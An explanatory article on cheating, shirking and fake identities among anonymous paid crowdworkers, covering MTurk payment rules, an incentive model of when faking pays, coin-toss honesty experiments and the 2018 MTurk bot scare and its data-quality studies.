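# Fabrication and shirking by anonymous paid online workers

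## How anonymous online work is paid, and when faking it pays

Crowdwork is paid work that people do over the internet, usually in small pieces, for payers who never meet them. The people who do it are called crowdworkers, and the payer, which may be a university laboratory, a company or a computer program, is called the requester. Typical jobs are tagging a photograph, typing up a receipt, answering a psychologist's questionnaire or judging which of two chatbot answers is better. The requester generally knows the worker only by an account number and sees only the finished work. A worker can therefore invent answers, click through without reading, lie about their country or have software do the job, and the result may look much like honest work.

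Much of what researchers know about pay and faking in anonymous online work comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small tasks that Amazon launched in 2005. MTurk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Its successors pay workers through variations on the same payment cycle.

### From posting to payment

Six Silberman and Lilly Irani, who ran Turkopticon, a website where MTurk workers reviewed requesters, described how MTurk tasks were paid in *Operating an employer reputation system*. A requester posted a task with a fixed reward, usually under 50 cents, and paid Amazon a fee of 20% to 45% on top. Workers browsed the listings, accepted a task and submitted their answer before a timer ran out. The worker was paid if the requester approved the submission and got nothing if the requester rejected it, though the requester could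 still keep and use rejected work. If the requester did nothing, MTurk approved the submission automatically after at most 30 days.

Amazon advised requesters, in its guide *Approving and rejecting work*, to reject work only when the worker was plainly making no effort, and not when the instructions had been unclear. Its *Participation Agreement* required "good cause" for a rejection but kept Amazon out of disputes. Requesters had to type a reason, and Silberman and Irani note that some typed "X". Many left the decision to software. One common program gave the same photograph to two workers, paid both if they agreed, and gave it to a third if they did not. Whoever was in the minority went unpaid, even if their answer was correct.

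*Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications* (Zhang and van der Schaar, 2011) describes how the timing of payment gives one side a reason to cheat. A worker who is paid in advance does best by keeping the money and doing nothing, while a requester who pays afterwards does best by claiming that the work was bad. MTurk paid afterwards, so its rules favored the requester, although automatic approval gave workers back some of the advantage.

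The approval rating, the share of a worker's reviewed submissions that requesters had approved, was supposed to make the arrangement work. *TurkPrime.com*, a paper on a research tool of that name, notes that rejections stayed on a worker's permanent record and that requesters could screen workers by rating. Most researchers came to require a rating of 95% and at least 100 completed tasks, according to *Tapped out or barely tapped*, a study of MTurk sampling. A worker below the cutoff lost access to much of the better-paid work.

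Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, is gentler on workers. Researchers have 21 days to review a submission before it is approved automatically, according to Prolific's *Submissions guide*, and Prolific removes participants who collect too many rejections. It also limits how many submissions a researcher may reject, according to *How do I reject or return a submission*. Where a participant made some effort but the data are poor, Prolific suggests paying and leaving the data out of the analysis, so the worker loses nothing even though the researcher noticed the bad work.

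An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys for rewards, typically points they exchange for gift cards. The panel company recruits them and sells their answers to clients, sometimes through other firms, so the client may be several steps removed from the person answering. Surveys often open with questions that screen for the kind of people the client wants. Those who do not fit may earn little or nothing, so they have a reason to lie about who they are.

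AI training contractors write, correct and grade the text that developers use to build chatbots. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reports that AI laboratories now tend to use specialized vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts, instead of an open marketplace. These jobs can last weeks and pay by the hour as well as by the piece. A contractor can therefore cheat on hours as well as answers, but also has more to lose if dismissed.

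Delivery apps are included here because they also pay strangers per job. The courier marks the order as delivered and often sends a photograph as proof of completion (the photo, screenshot, link or message that a worker sends to show that the task was done). The app also has the location of the courier's phone, and a delivery, unlike a survey, has a customer who notices if the work isn't done.

### Five things that reports run together

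News stories and academic papers alike use words such as "fraud", "bots" and "bad data" for quite different behavior.

| Behavior | What the worker does | Intent to deceive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carelessness | Skims, misreads or loses attention | No |
| Shirking | Takes the pay while giving less effort than agreed, for instance by clicking at random | Usually, since random clicks pass for considered answers |
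| Fabrication | Hands in invented answers, records or evidence as if the work had been done | Yes |
| False identity | Works through a fraudulent account: one bought, rented, duplicated or opened under a false name or location | Yes, about who is working |
| Automation | Has a script or a language model produce the answer | Only if the requester wanted a person's own work and the worker hides the software |

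The rows overlap. Someone may rent an American account to take a survey and then answer every question sincerely, or may use the same account to paste in text from a chatbot. Automation is the hardest to classify. MTurk's rules forbade workers from substituting software for their own judgment, and under Amazon's *Acceptable Use Policy* a worker who used a bot to answer tasks could lose both the account and the unpaid balance. But experienced workers ran scripts all day to find and sort tasks, and Amazon largely let them do so at their own risk.

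Requesters can seldom tell these behaviors apart from the evidence they have. A worker who fails an attention check, a question with an obvious right answer included to catch people who are not reading, may have been tired or clicking at random. The worker may also read English badly and be using somebody else's account, or may be a script. The number of failed checks therefore measures unusable answers, and gives only a rough upper limit on how many of the workers who failed meant to deceive.

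### The incentive in one formula

A short calculation shows when deliberate cheating is worth it. A worker has accepted a task that pays *w*, and would pay *c* to avoid the effort of doing it properly. Losing the account would cost the worker *V* in future earnings. The requester catches a faked submission with probability *p*, and a worker who is caught loses both the pay and the account. The calculation assumes for now that requesters always pay for honest work.

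An honest worker ends up with the pay and the account, less the effort:

*w* + *V* − *c*

A faker keeps the pay and the account only when nobody notices, which on average is worth:

(1 − *p*)(*w* + *V*)

Faking pays when the second amount is larger than the first. Subtract *w* + *V* from both, change the signs, and what remains is:

***c* > *p*(*w* + *V*)**

A worker gains by faking when the effort saved is worth more than the expected loss from being caught. Suppose, for illustration, that a survey pays $2, faking it saves $1.50 of effort, and a worker who is caught loses both the payment and an account worth $8. An honest worker ends up with $8.50, counting the account. Faking is worth $9 on average if the requester catches one fake in ten, and $8 if the requester catches one in five. The break-even point is $1.50 divided by $10, so faking pays when *p*, the chance of being caught, is below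 15%.

If the same worker uses a throwaway account, *V* = 0 and only the $2 is at stake. The threshold rises to $1.50 divided by $2, so the requester would have to catch more than 75% of fakes to make honest work the better choice. Few requesters check that well, which is why platforms rely so heavily on *V*.

Pay also affects who accepts the task. If the reward drops to $1, the honest worker would lose 50 cents by accepting and so declines it, but the faker still gains as long as *p* is below about 11%. Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist whom Silberman and Irani quote, argued in 2010 that MTurk was already in a similar spiral, in which requesters could not tell good workers from bad, paid everyone as if they were bad, and so drove the good ones out.

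### How large p and V really are

In the formula, a fake counts as caught only if the requester refuses to pay for it, and requesters on MTurk rarely refused. Moss, in *How Can You Get High-Quality Data from Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, gives a rejection rate of 0.5% across more than 40 million surveys submitted through the tools of CloudResearch, a company that sells access to vetted workers and so benefits if the ordinary rating looks useless. Most of those submissions may have been honest, so *p* could be higher than 0.5%. But even if every rejected survey was fake, *p* could reach 15% only if fakes made up no more than about one submission in thirty. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports a later test by CloudResearch staff and an outside psychologist, in which only 72% of workers with the usual 95% rating passed every attention check.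 Some of the rest were surely just careless, but it is hard to believe that fewer than one in thirty was faking, so *p* for surveys on MTurk was probably well under the 15% of the example.

According to the same study, the leniency arises because a researcher who rejects bad work has to deal with the trouble, including angry messages, while the benefit goes to whoever hires that worker next. Nearly half of researchers never rejected anything.

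This made the approval rating less useful. Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti, in *Reputation as a sufficient condition for data quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, had found that workers rated above 95% rarely failed attention checks, but that was when data quality on the platform was better. By 2024, workers above 95% gave data practically no better than workers hired with no filter, according to *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*. Almost everybody had a rating that high. Matherly (2019), in *A panel for lemons*, attributed the similar ratings to generous reviewing and recommended a cutoff of 99%.

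Measuring approval as a percentage also protects old accounts. A worker with 1,000 approvals could take 52 rejections and stay above 95%, whereas one with 20 approvals would fall below it at the second. An established worker therefore lost only the pay and a small part of *V* from a single rejection, much less than the formula implies. The loss was larger if Amazon intervened. Amazon said in *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools* that it investigated workers with frequent rejections and suspended those who were not doing the tasks themselves.

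### Cheap accounts

Suspension hurts only workers who cannot easily come back. Zhang and van der Schaar prove that a platform can make effort worthwhile by temporarily shutting out workers with bad records, but they assume that workers stay on the site for a long time and keep their records. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask what happens when people can change their names at will. They model strangers who meet in random pairs, where each gains by cheating the other but both do better if neither cheats. If names are fixed, everyone stays honest under a simple rule of cooperating with newcomers and people who behaved last time, and punishing those who did not. The rule fails when people can change names, because a cheat can return under a new one and others will cooperate with them as a newcomer.

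In their model, the remedy that still works is to treat newcomers badly until they have proved themselves, which harms the honest ones. They also prove that when the population is large and people make occasional mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation. On MTurk, the demand for 100 completed tasks was a hurdle of this kind, and *Tapped out or barely tapped* reports that close to 35% of workers fall below that number.

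Dues keep *V* high only if every worker has to pay them personally. A worker who can buy a seasoned account for $1 risks only $1 by cheating, however much the old account could have earned, so *V* can never be higher than the price of a replacement. In the example, a $1 replacement raises the threshold from 15% to 50%. Worker accounts were in fact traded. Amazon said it worked to shut down websites where they changed hands, and described checks on identity papers, phone numbers and devices meant to hold each person to one account. Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, which raises the price of a new identity but keeps out honest people who cannot afford it.

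### What the formula leaves out

Experiments on honesty have found that many people dislike lying enough to give up money to avoid it. If *m* is the amount a worker would give up to avoid lying, faking pays only when *c* > *p*(*w* + *V*) + *m*. With an *m* of 50 cents, the threshold in the example falls from 15% to 10%. A worker with an *m* of $1.50 would not fake the survey even if nobody ever checked.

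The assumption that requesters always pay for honest work was also too optimistic. *Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) collected 1,092 comments about MTurk's terms from 391 American workers, and 437 of the comments dealt with rejection. Workers described surveys that issued faulty completion codes, a requester who faulted them for skipping a section that did not exist, and unanswered messages. Because the researchers had asked directly about unpaid rejection, the count reflects what workers resented but doesn't measure how often it happened. In another survey, *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, fewer than 2% of respondents mentioned careless rejection or unpaid work as a frustration.

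Even rare wrongful rejections make faking more attractive. If requesters reject honest work with probability *r*, and the worker loses as much as a caught faker does, faking pays when *c* > (*p* − *r*)(*w* + *V*). With *r* at 5%, faking in the example pays whenever *p* is below 20%. If instructions are so unclear that careful workers are rejected as often as fakers, *p* equals *r*, and no penalty gives workers a reason to do the task properly.

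## How honestly people report when no one can check

The last term in the incentive formula is the money a worker would give up to avoid lying. Economists estimate it by having people report something that only they can see and paying them according to the report. Because nobody can catch a liar, someone who cared only about money would always claim the highest prize. People who claim less must dislike lying, or dislike looking like liars.

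### Working out the lies from a group's reports

The usual method comes from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). A participant rolls a die in private, reports the result and earns more for a higher number. Other researchers use a coin and pay participants who report one particular side. The experimenter can't tell whether a person who reports a six rolled one, but a fair die lands on six only one time in six, so if a third of a large group report a six, some of them are lying.

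Suppose 100 people each toss a coin once, heads wins a prize, and 65 of them report heads. About 50 should really have tossed heads, and they have no reason to say otherwise. The other 15 reports must come from the 50 or so people who tossed tails, so about 30% of the losers lied. In general, if a share *s* of the group reports the winning side and a share *q* of the losers lie, then *s* = ½ + ½*q*, which gives:

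*q* = 2*s* − 1

The estimate is rough in small groups. Chance alone commonly moves the number of heads in 100 tosses by five in either direction, which shifts *q* by ten percentage points. The estimate also depends on the assumption that everyone tosses the coin and only losers lie, which is false if some people skip the toss and make up a result.

In many experiments, each person tosses a coin ten times. *q* is then the share of losing tosses that people misreport, not the share of people who lie. A *q* of 20% could mean that one person in five lies about every losing toss, or that everyone reports one of their about five losing tosses as a win.

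The method works only because the experimenter knows what honest reports would look like. If a requester asks workers whether they used a chatbot and 10% say yes, the requester doesn't know what percentage would have said yes if everyone had answered honestly.

### How much of the possible gain people take

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies that used this method, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die pays a dollar per dot, honest reports average $3.50 and the largest possible claim is $6, so a group that took a quarter of the difference would average about $4.13. With a coin, about 62.5% of the reports would be wins. In a coin-toss experiment, the share of the possible gain that people take equals *q*, so *q* in the experiments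 below can be compared with 25%.

Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest, and these two motives seem to limit lying. *Honest Lies* tried to separate them in an experiment where participants predicted die rolls and then reported the results themselves. Participants who planned to lie could have earned more by adjusting their predictions to fit the lie, but few did. While 95% gave up some money to appear honest, only 44% showed a preference for honesty itself. People cheated as much as they could once they had established an honest appearance.

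That is not reassuring for crowdwork, where submissions have to look honest enough for approval but workers have little personal reputation to protect.

In *The Truth About Lies* (2019), Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments with 44,050 choices because earlier findings about when people cheat were unclear and in places contradictory. The experiments used coins, dice, puzzles, and games in which one player can mislead another. The subject pool and the setting both complicate the results from Mechanical Turk.

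### The coin toss on Mechanical Turk

In *Honesty in an Online Labor Market* (2011), Suri, Goldstein and Mason found about as much dishonesty on MTurk as laboratory studies had, according to Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues in *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (2015). A later experiment that compared students and MTurk workers directly found that the MTurk workers lied more.

In that experiment, reported in *Further from the Truth*, Dickinson and McEvoy (2020) asked 654 people to toss a coin ten times and report the number of heads. Some were students in a university laboratory, others were students from the same pool who took part online, and the rest were American MTurk workers with the usual 95% rating. About half of each group received a flat payment, and the other half received an extra 25 cents for every head they reported. The last column of the table applies the formula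 for *q* to the people paid for each head they reported.

| Group | Average heads, flat pay | Average heads, paid per head | Share of possible gain taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students in the laboratory | 5.13 | 5.66 | 13% |
| Students online | 4.67 | 5.28 | 6% |
| MTurk workers | 5.16 | 6.15 | 23% |

The MTurk workers were close to the 25% yardstick. Students claimed no more heads online than in the laboratory, contrary to Dickinson and McEvoy's prediction. The researchers conclude that anonymity matters more than distance, since they could identify the online students but not the MTurk workers. That may be right, but the MTurk workers were also a different set of people, and their guaranteed pay was $1, compared with $5 for the students, so more than half of their expected earnings depended on the coin.

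The 6% for the online students is probably too low. Those on flat pay had nothing to gain from any particular answer, yet they averaged 4.67 heads, somewhat fewer than a group of that size would usually toss. Dickinson and McEvoy also recorded response times, and suspect that more people online put in "fake effort", meaning they never tossed the coin. If some people were inventing numbers, it is better to compare each group with its own members on flat pay than with a benchmark of five heads. Payment per head raised the average report by 0.53 in the laboratory, 0.61 among the online students and 0.99 on MTurk. By that measure, students were about equally dishonest online and in the laboratory, and the MTurk workers were still the most dishonest.

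The survey also contained an attention check, which ten of the 121 MTurk workers paid per head failed. Without them, the group's average rises from 6.15 heads to 6.50, or 30% of the possible gain from lying. The ten must have reported only about two heads each, which earned them less than they could have claimed and suggests carelessness or random answers. Excluding inattentive workers made the sample look more dishonest because workers had to read the instructions to know that reporting more heads would earn them more.

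*Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* (2021) found that a substantial majority of MTurk workers both shirked and lied in a coin-toss task. This may be compatible with the 23% figure, even though it sounds much worse. If people misreport 23% of losing tosses in a series of ten, they report little more than one false head each on average, so most people could be lying slightly.

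In the same study, researchers asked some workers to take a voluntary oath beforehand to tell the truth. The oath reduced the share of people telling "big" lies by roughly 27% but had no effect on shirking. A worker who skips the tosses and writes down five heads may not feel they have broken such an oath. When the researchers requested the oath after the task instead, workers who had shirked or lied were less likely to agree to it.

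### Reporting to a person or to a machine

Crowdworkers usually submit their answers through a web form, which may itself make lying easier. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) had 468 students in Zurich toss a coin ten times at home and paid them 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for every success they reported. The researchers randomly assigned each student to tell an experimenter the results over Skype with the video off, type them to an experimenter in a chat, call a system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices, or fill in a web form. Everyone reported the same information in the same words, and the experimenters promised not to ask questions about it.

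| How students reported | Successes reported | Losing tosses misreported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call with a person | 53.5% and 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Call with a recorded voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Web form | 62.0% and 61.3% | 23.4% |

The rows with two percentages show conditions that the researchers ran in 2013 and repeated a year later with new students. The results barely changed, which is good evidence that the difference between the call and the form was real, though its size is less certain. Maréchal and colleagues say that people cheated about three times as much with a machine, but the margin of error for the first set of calls ranges from no cheating to about 14%. In a second experiment, 380 other students used a web form, and their misreporting rate was about 17%.

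Typing instead of speaking made little difference as long as a person received the answers. A recorded human voice did not make reports more honest. Maréchal and colleagues' explanation is that people care about their social image and do not want the person they are dealing with to think badly of them. If so, the presence of a person should mainly discourage claims that look suspicious, and the reports fit that prediction. If students reported their tosses honestly, we would expect 5.5% to claim eight or more successes. Among students who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven successes were also more common than chance would produce, but by about the same amount in both groups, which suggests that students were willing to tell a person a small, believable lie.

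The researchers also considered fear of punishment and time pressure as explanations. If students had cheated less with a person because they feared being caught, cautious students should have reacted most strongly to the person, but they did not. Students reported very low and almost equal time pressure in both settings. In a separate survey, 156 MTurk workers who imagined taking part expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion when reporting to the recorded voice. That supports the social-image explanation, although people may not predict their own behavior well.

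Maréchal and colleagues found a difference between reporting by phone call and by web form, but they mention two earlier studies, published in 2014 and 2015, that found no significant difference between telephone and computer. They object that the earlier studies changed two things at once, speech versus text and person versus machine. Their own comparison also changed both, so the objection does not explain the conflicting results.

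#### When the machine seems to be watching

None of these machines was an AI in the current sense. The recorded voice asked for the results but could not react to them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), an experimental paper on lying when a machine can detect untrue statements, cites earlier findings that people cheat less in front of a robot or an on-screen character than when alone. This happens if the robot or character signals that it is aware of the situation, even when it cannot intervene. Maréchal and colleagues cite another study in which a humanlike robot reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did. A chatbot that comments on a worker's answers might therefore discourage lying more than a recording does, but experiments with robots in the same room are weak evidence about an online chatbot.

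Whether the requester is a person or an AI may matter little in ordinary crowdwork. Workers on sites like MTurk already submit their answers through a form and rarely deal with anyone, so an AI that posts tasks the same way removes little human contact. The loss would be greater in jobs where a supervisor now talks to the worker.

#### Dishonest people prefer the form

The second Zurich experiment tested whether people who cheat would avoid reporting to a person. The 380 students first reported ten coin tosses through a web form. They then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report those results in a call or through the form. They split almost evenly, but students were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional success they had claimed in the first round. A student who had claimed ten successes was therefore nearly 20 points more likely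 to choose the form than one who had claimed five.

Some students with high scores were just lucky, so actual cheaters probably preferred the form more strongly than high scorers as a group did. Maréchal and colleagues propose that companies offer customers both channels and audit those who avoid talking to a person. Most crowdwork sites offer only the form, which may attract people who prefer it.

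### From coin tosses to paid work

Behavior in these games is somewhat related to behavior outside them. Maréchal and colleagues list studies in which people who reported suspiciously good results were also more likely to break prison rules, misbehave at school, miss work or travel without a ticket. Kröll and Rustagi, in *Shades of Dishonesty and Cheating in Informal Milk Markets in India*, combined the die roll with Bluetooth technology to measure milk sellers' honesty more precisely, and compared it with their cheating in the market. Such studies indicate who is more likely to cheat, but they don't show that if people take 25% of the possible gain in a game, 25% of paid surveys will contain invented answers.

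The rate may differ partly because the tasks take different amounts of effort. Tossing a coin takes seconds, so an honest participant gives up little besides the prize. A crowdworker who invents the answers to a 20-minute survey avoids nearly all the work and still collects the full payment. Clicking through a questionnaire may also feel less like lying than reporting heads after tossing tails, so a dislike of lying would do less to prevent it. The oath experiment is consistent with this, since a promise to tell the truth did nothing to stop workers from skipping the tosses.

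Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues studied cheating in settings closer to ordinary online work. Their experiments covered 632 students taking online exams in India and 2,378 MTurk workers in India and the United States. The rules barred participants from visiting other websites during the task. To catch individual cheaters, the researchers looked for copied text in the answers and set up a "honey pot", a decoy website that showed who had gone online for help.

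In the exams, between 26% and 34% of students cheated when there was no special message. The researchers put less weight on the absolute rate for MTurk because it depends heavily on what the task pays. In both settings, a stern warning about the consequences cut cheating roughly in half. An honor code reduced it only slightly, and that reduction could have been due to chance. In the incentive formula, the warning would work by increasing the risk or loss people expect. A coin-toss experiment has no risk of being caught and no penalty to lose by, so it can't measure how people respond to enforcement.

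MTurk workers who spent more hours on the site were also more likely to cheat. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people stay honest to protect their accounts, since heavy users had the most to lose. They may have learned how rarely requesters check, or they may have been in more of a hurry, but the correlation doesn't show which.

Regular workers have many more opportunities to lie than participants in an experiment. Maréchal and colleagues found no sign that students started honestly and cheated later, but ten tosses take only a few minutes. Someone who submits similar tasks for months has time to learn which false answers requesters accept.

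Repetition can also expose a liar. Someone who misreports a quarter of their losing tosses will claim about six heads in ten, which is common among honest people. Over 100 tosses, they will claim about 62 or 63 heads, a result an honest person would get only about once in 100 tries. To detect this, a requester must know what honest results look like and be able to link a worker's submissions. A worker can prevent that linking by spreading the lies over several accounts.

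These experiments probably also included few professional fraudsters. The Zurich researchers invited only people who had taken part in earlier laboratory studies, and they knew every participant's name and email address. Even the MTurk workers had good ratings, and they did only a single short task. By contrast, an open survey that pays every new account attracts people who have found a way to profit from it, and one person may answer many times.

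A small group of dishonest people can supply a large share of a survey's responses by using multiple accounts. Suppose that 95 honest people each complete a survey once, while five fraudsters each complete it 20 times through different accounts. The fraudsters make up 5% of the people but supply 100 of the 195 responses, or 51%. A coin-toss experiment that tested each of these 100 people once would find that most were honest, even though most of the survey responses were fake.

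## Mechanical Turk's 2018 bot scare and what lay behind it

In the summer of 2018, researchers who used MTurk began to suspect that bots were filling in their surveys. On August 7, Max Hui Bai, a psychology graduate student at the University of Minnesota, asked a Facebook group whether anyone else had noticed a drop in quality. His surveys had come back full of nonsense answers to open-ended questions, according to a *Wired* report quoted in the forum thread *Amazon Turk woes bots the software we love to hate*. Other researchers had seen the same thing. When asked for an explanation, some workers had typed "NICE" or "good study".

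Many of the bad responses also had the same latitude and longitude, so it looked as though one machine was submitting survey after survey. That month, TurkPrime (2018), now called CloudResearch, wrote that researchers were consumed with worry about bots and faked locations.

The coordinates are less exact than they look. Survey software records each internet connection's numerical (IP) address, and a lookup service estimates where that address is. The service may give dozens of addresses across a wide area the same coordinates, so two strangers in one city can seem to be in the same spot. But the Association for Psychological Science's *These Aren’t the Bots You’re Looking For* reported that TurkPrime traced about 60 of the repeated locations to server farms, which house large numbers of computers that people can use remotely to connect to the internet. A worker in another country who connects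 through one in New Jersey appears to be in New Jersey.

Workers abroad had a good reason to pose as Americans, because tasks reserved for Americans tended to pay more. To do so, they needed accounts that passed as American. Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, suspect that people living abroad were using accounts opened with American credit cards.

### People, not programs

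In September 2018, Moss and Litman published *After the Bot Scare*, a study of the suspect workers. Both worked for the company that had traced the server farms, which also offered researchers tools for blocking them. In the company's records of more than 15 million submissions, they found 560 workers who had sent over 80% of their work from known server farms. More than 140 of these workers took a survey for $2, and Moss and Litman compared this group with 100 workers whose locations raised no suspicion.

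Nobody in either group failed the tests for bots. One test was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is easy for people but hard for programs. The other was an extra answer box that people couldn't see but a form-filling program would complete. The server-farm workers did seem to be foreign. When shown a picture of an eggplant, 89% of them called it a "brinjal", the Indian English word, while 95% of the comparison group called it an eggplant. Most of them also failed a short test of basic English that 96% of the comparison group passed.

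More than half of the server-farm workers answered a personality questionnaire about as inconsistently as someone clicking at random. But they coped with short, simple questions. Seeing a low figure for the height of Mount Everest made them guess lower, a familiar human bias. Their guesses were closer to the truth than the comparison group's.

They also took nearly twice as long to complete the survey. This seems to contradict Ryan (2020), who in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk* describes such workers as mostly clicking through as fast as possible. Both could be true if the workers clicked quickly but kept several surveys open at once. Moss and Litman suggest that they did, and that they also read English slowly.

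A CAPTCHA cannot rule out a person who solves the puzzle and then lets a script do the rest. The vocabulary and the Everest guesses are better evidence that the workers were human, but they come only from heavy users of server farms who accepted the invitation.

Litman and his team published further studies in 2026, summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. When a survey looked like a bot had filled it in, the team invited the participant to a video interview, and those who came were people. The interviews can't show how many of those who never replied were bots, since a bot would not turn up. But the team also found social networks where people shared ways to get into surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker accounts for sale. In *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, Moss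 describes a global trade of click farms, people who rent out accounts, and influencers who run courses in survey fraud.

Some workers probably used several accounts at once. About 5% of the responses in Ahler and colleagues' first survey came from an IP address that appeared more than once. Most of these repeat submissions started or finished within a minute of each other, which would happen if one person were using several devices. Housemates who told each other about the survey could also have produced this pattern.

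### How much of the data was bad

A team of political scientists checked the IP addresses in 37 of their MTurk surveys, which went back to 2013 and had 24,610 respondents. Every survey had asked for Americans with an approval rating of at least 95%. The team reported early results in *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). In the summer and fall of 2018, about 20% of respondents had foreign addresses or were masking their location. About 18% of the visible foreign addresses were in Venezuela and 12% in India, but workers who hid their location may have come from other countries.

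The political scientists then ran two surveys to see whether these respondents gave worse answers. The August survey had 576 respondents, 17% of whom had masked or foreign addresses. Its five checks included whether people's age matched their year of birth and whether they could describe what the survey had asked them to do. Only 2.8% of respondents with ordinary American addresses failed at least one check, compared with 24% of those with masked addresses and 32% of those with visible foreign ones.

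The September survey had 1,440 respondents, 26% of whom had masked or foreign addresses, and it included two attention checks. Among respondents with ordinary American addresses, 59% passed both, compared with 31% of those with masked addresses. But respondents with ordinary addresses were so much more numerous that they made up over 60% of those who failed at least one check. Some of them may have been foreign workers whose masking went undetected, but masked locations clearly don't explain all the careless answers.

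Ahler and colleagues surveyed 2,000 workers on August 17, 2018, again requiring the 95% rating. About 20% of responses came from suspicious addresses, meaning ones that were foreign, repeated, missing or on a blacklist for links to abuse. They also asked about rare traits, such as having an artificial limb or a gang member in the family, and flagged anyone who claimed two or more. In total, 25% of responses looked untrustworthy.

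When they repeated the exercise with 409 workers in July 2020, the total was 27%, but the reasons had changed. Amazon had tightened its identity checks in 2019, and the share of suspicious addresses had halved to about 10%, while the share of people claiming two or more rare traits had risen from 6% to 21%. The total rose to about 35% when they included people who wrote the date with the day first, contrary to American habit, or wrote no date.

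Ahler and colleagues call the people who claimed rare traits "trolls" who answer for fun. Some of these people said they had given humorous or insincere answers, but people who weren't reading could have ticked that option too. Litman's team found that problem respondents said yes more often than no, probably to qualify for more studies. Someone with that habit would also say yes when asked if they had an artificial limb, so the increase in these claims may reflect automatic agreement more than joking.

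#### Was 2018 a sudden break?

Suspicious IP addresses were already common in 2015. The political scientists traced more than 15% of responses to them that April, and Ahler and colleagues found about 18% in two other surveys from that year. If the share barely changed, these addresses alone cannot explain why researchers noticed so much nonsense in 2018.

In *An MTurk Crisis?*, Chmielewski and Kucker (2020) compared four waves of data collected before, during and after the summer of 2018. That summer, more participants failed validity checks, a widely used personality test became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. The problems continued to some extent afterwards. Because the study included data from before the scare, the decline can't be explained only by people starting to look for bad answers.

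In *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues ran the same survey repeatedly and cleaned the data the same way each time. A little over 2% of the responses were unusable in 2013, compared with almost 90% in 2022.

### What each warning sign catches

Each sign that researchers used to spot suspect responses also catches some honest people.

| Warning sign | Why it looks suspicious | Honest workers it may catch |
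| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated IP address | One person may be using several accounts | Family members, or students in the same dormitory |
| Repeated coordinates | The responses may come from one server farm | Strangers in the same city |
| Foreign address | The survey was only for Americans | Americans who are traveling or living abroad |
| Masked or blacklisted address | The worker may be hiding a foreign location | People who mask their address for privacy, or whose provider gave them an address that someone else misused |
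| Nonsense text | The worker did not read or understand the question | People who write badly or rush the comment box but answer the rest sincerely |
| Inconsistent answers | Sincere people should not contradict themselves | People who misread one item or see no contradiction |
| Several rare traits | Few people really have them all | People with several disabilities |
| Date with the day first | Americans normally put the month first | Immigrants who keep their old habit |

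The choice of lookup service also affects which responses are flagged. The political scientists tested the blacklist that Ahler and colleagues used and found that it flagged some customers of ordinary home internet providers such as Comcast, while missing some companies that rent out servers. The 16% of responses that Ahler and colleagues traced to blacklisted addresses in 2018 may therefore include some from honest Americans.

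In October 2018, the political scientists tried blocking suspicious IP addresses at the start of a survey. They first asked workers to turn off any masking software, so that people who used it for privacy could take part. The survey blocked 85 of the 406 people who tried to enter because their addresses were masked or foreign. Nobody used the appeal process, and only one person complained, saying he or she was an American abroad. The researchers took this as a sign that they had excluded few honest people, but honest workers might have moved on to another task instead of complaining.

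Attention checks can also miss dishonest workers, who may learn to spot them and answer only those questions properly. In *Noncompliant responding*, Barends and de Vries estimated that at least 2% of respondents in each of five MTurk datasets passed the checks but answered the rest of the questionnaire carelessly.

### Random answers hide real effects

An experiment usually compares two groups that see different versions of a question. People who answer at random give the same average answer in both groups, so they dilute the difference. If a share *f* of respondents answers at random, then:

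observed effect = (1 − *f*) × real effect

If a quarter of the sample clicks at random, a real difference of 12 points shrinks to 9.

Ahler and colleagues measured how much bad data weakened an experimental effect in a survey of 1,503 workers in June 2020, this time with no minimum approval rating. All the workers read that American unemployment had fallen slightly in 2016. The wording described that year either as when Barack Obama was president or as when Republicans controlled Congress. Respondents not flagged as suspicious rated the change 12.5 points more favorably when the wording pointed to their own party. The difference was 5.3 points among the 579 suspicious respondents and about 10 in the whole sample. Bad data also weakened the effect in a similar question about inflation, and the average reduction over the two questions was 28%.

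The number of respondents needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. An effect measured at 72% of its true size takes nearly twice as many respondents to detect with the same confidence, so a researcher who ignores the problem may conclude that a real effect does not exist.

The dilution was milder in the political scientists' August 2018 survey, where effects in the full sample were about 13% smaller than among respondents with ordinary addresses. The experiment's conclusions stayed the same.

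Bad answers also weakened correlations between traits. A correlation ranges from −1, when two things always move in opposite directions, to +1, when they always move together. Party and political ideology are closely linked in the United States, and their correlation was 0.86 among respondents with ordinary addresses but only 0.45 among those who masked their location. The masked respondents did nearly as well on a short political quiz, with 2.3 correct answers out of four compared with 2.7, but they took more than four times as long, probably because they looked up the answers.

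### Habitual agreement creates false correlations

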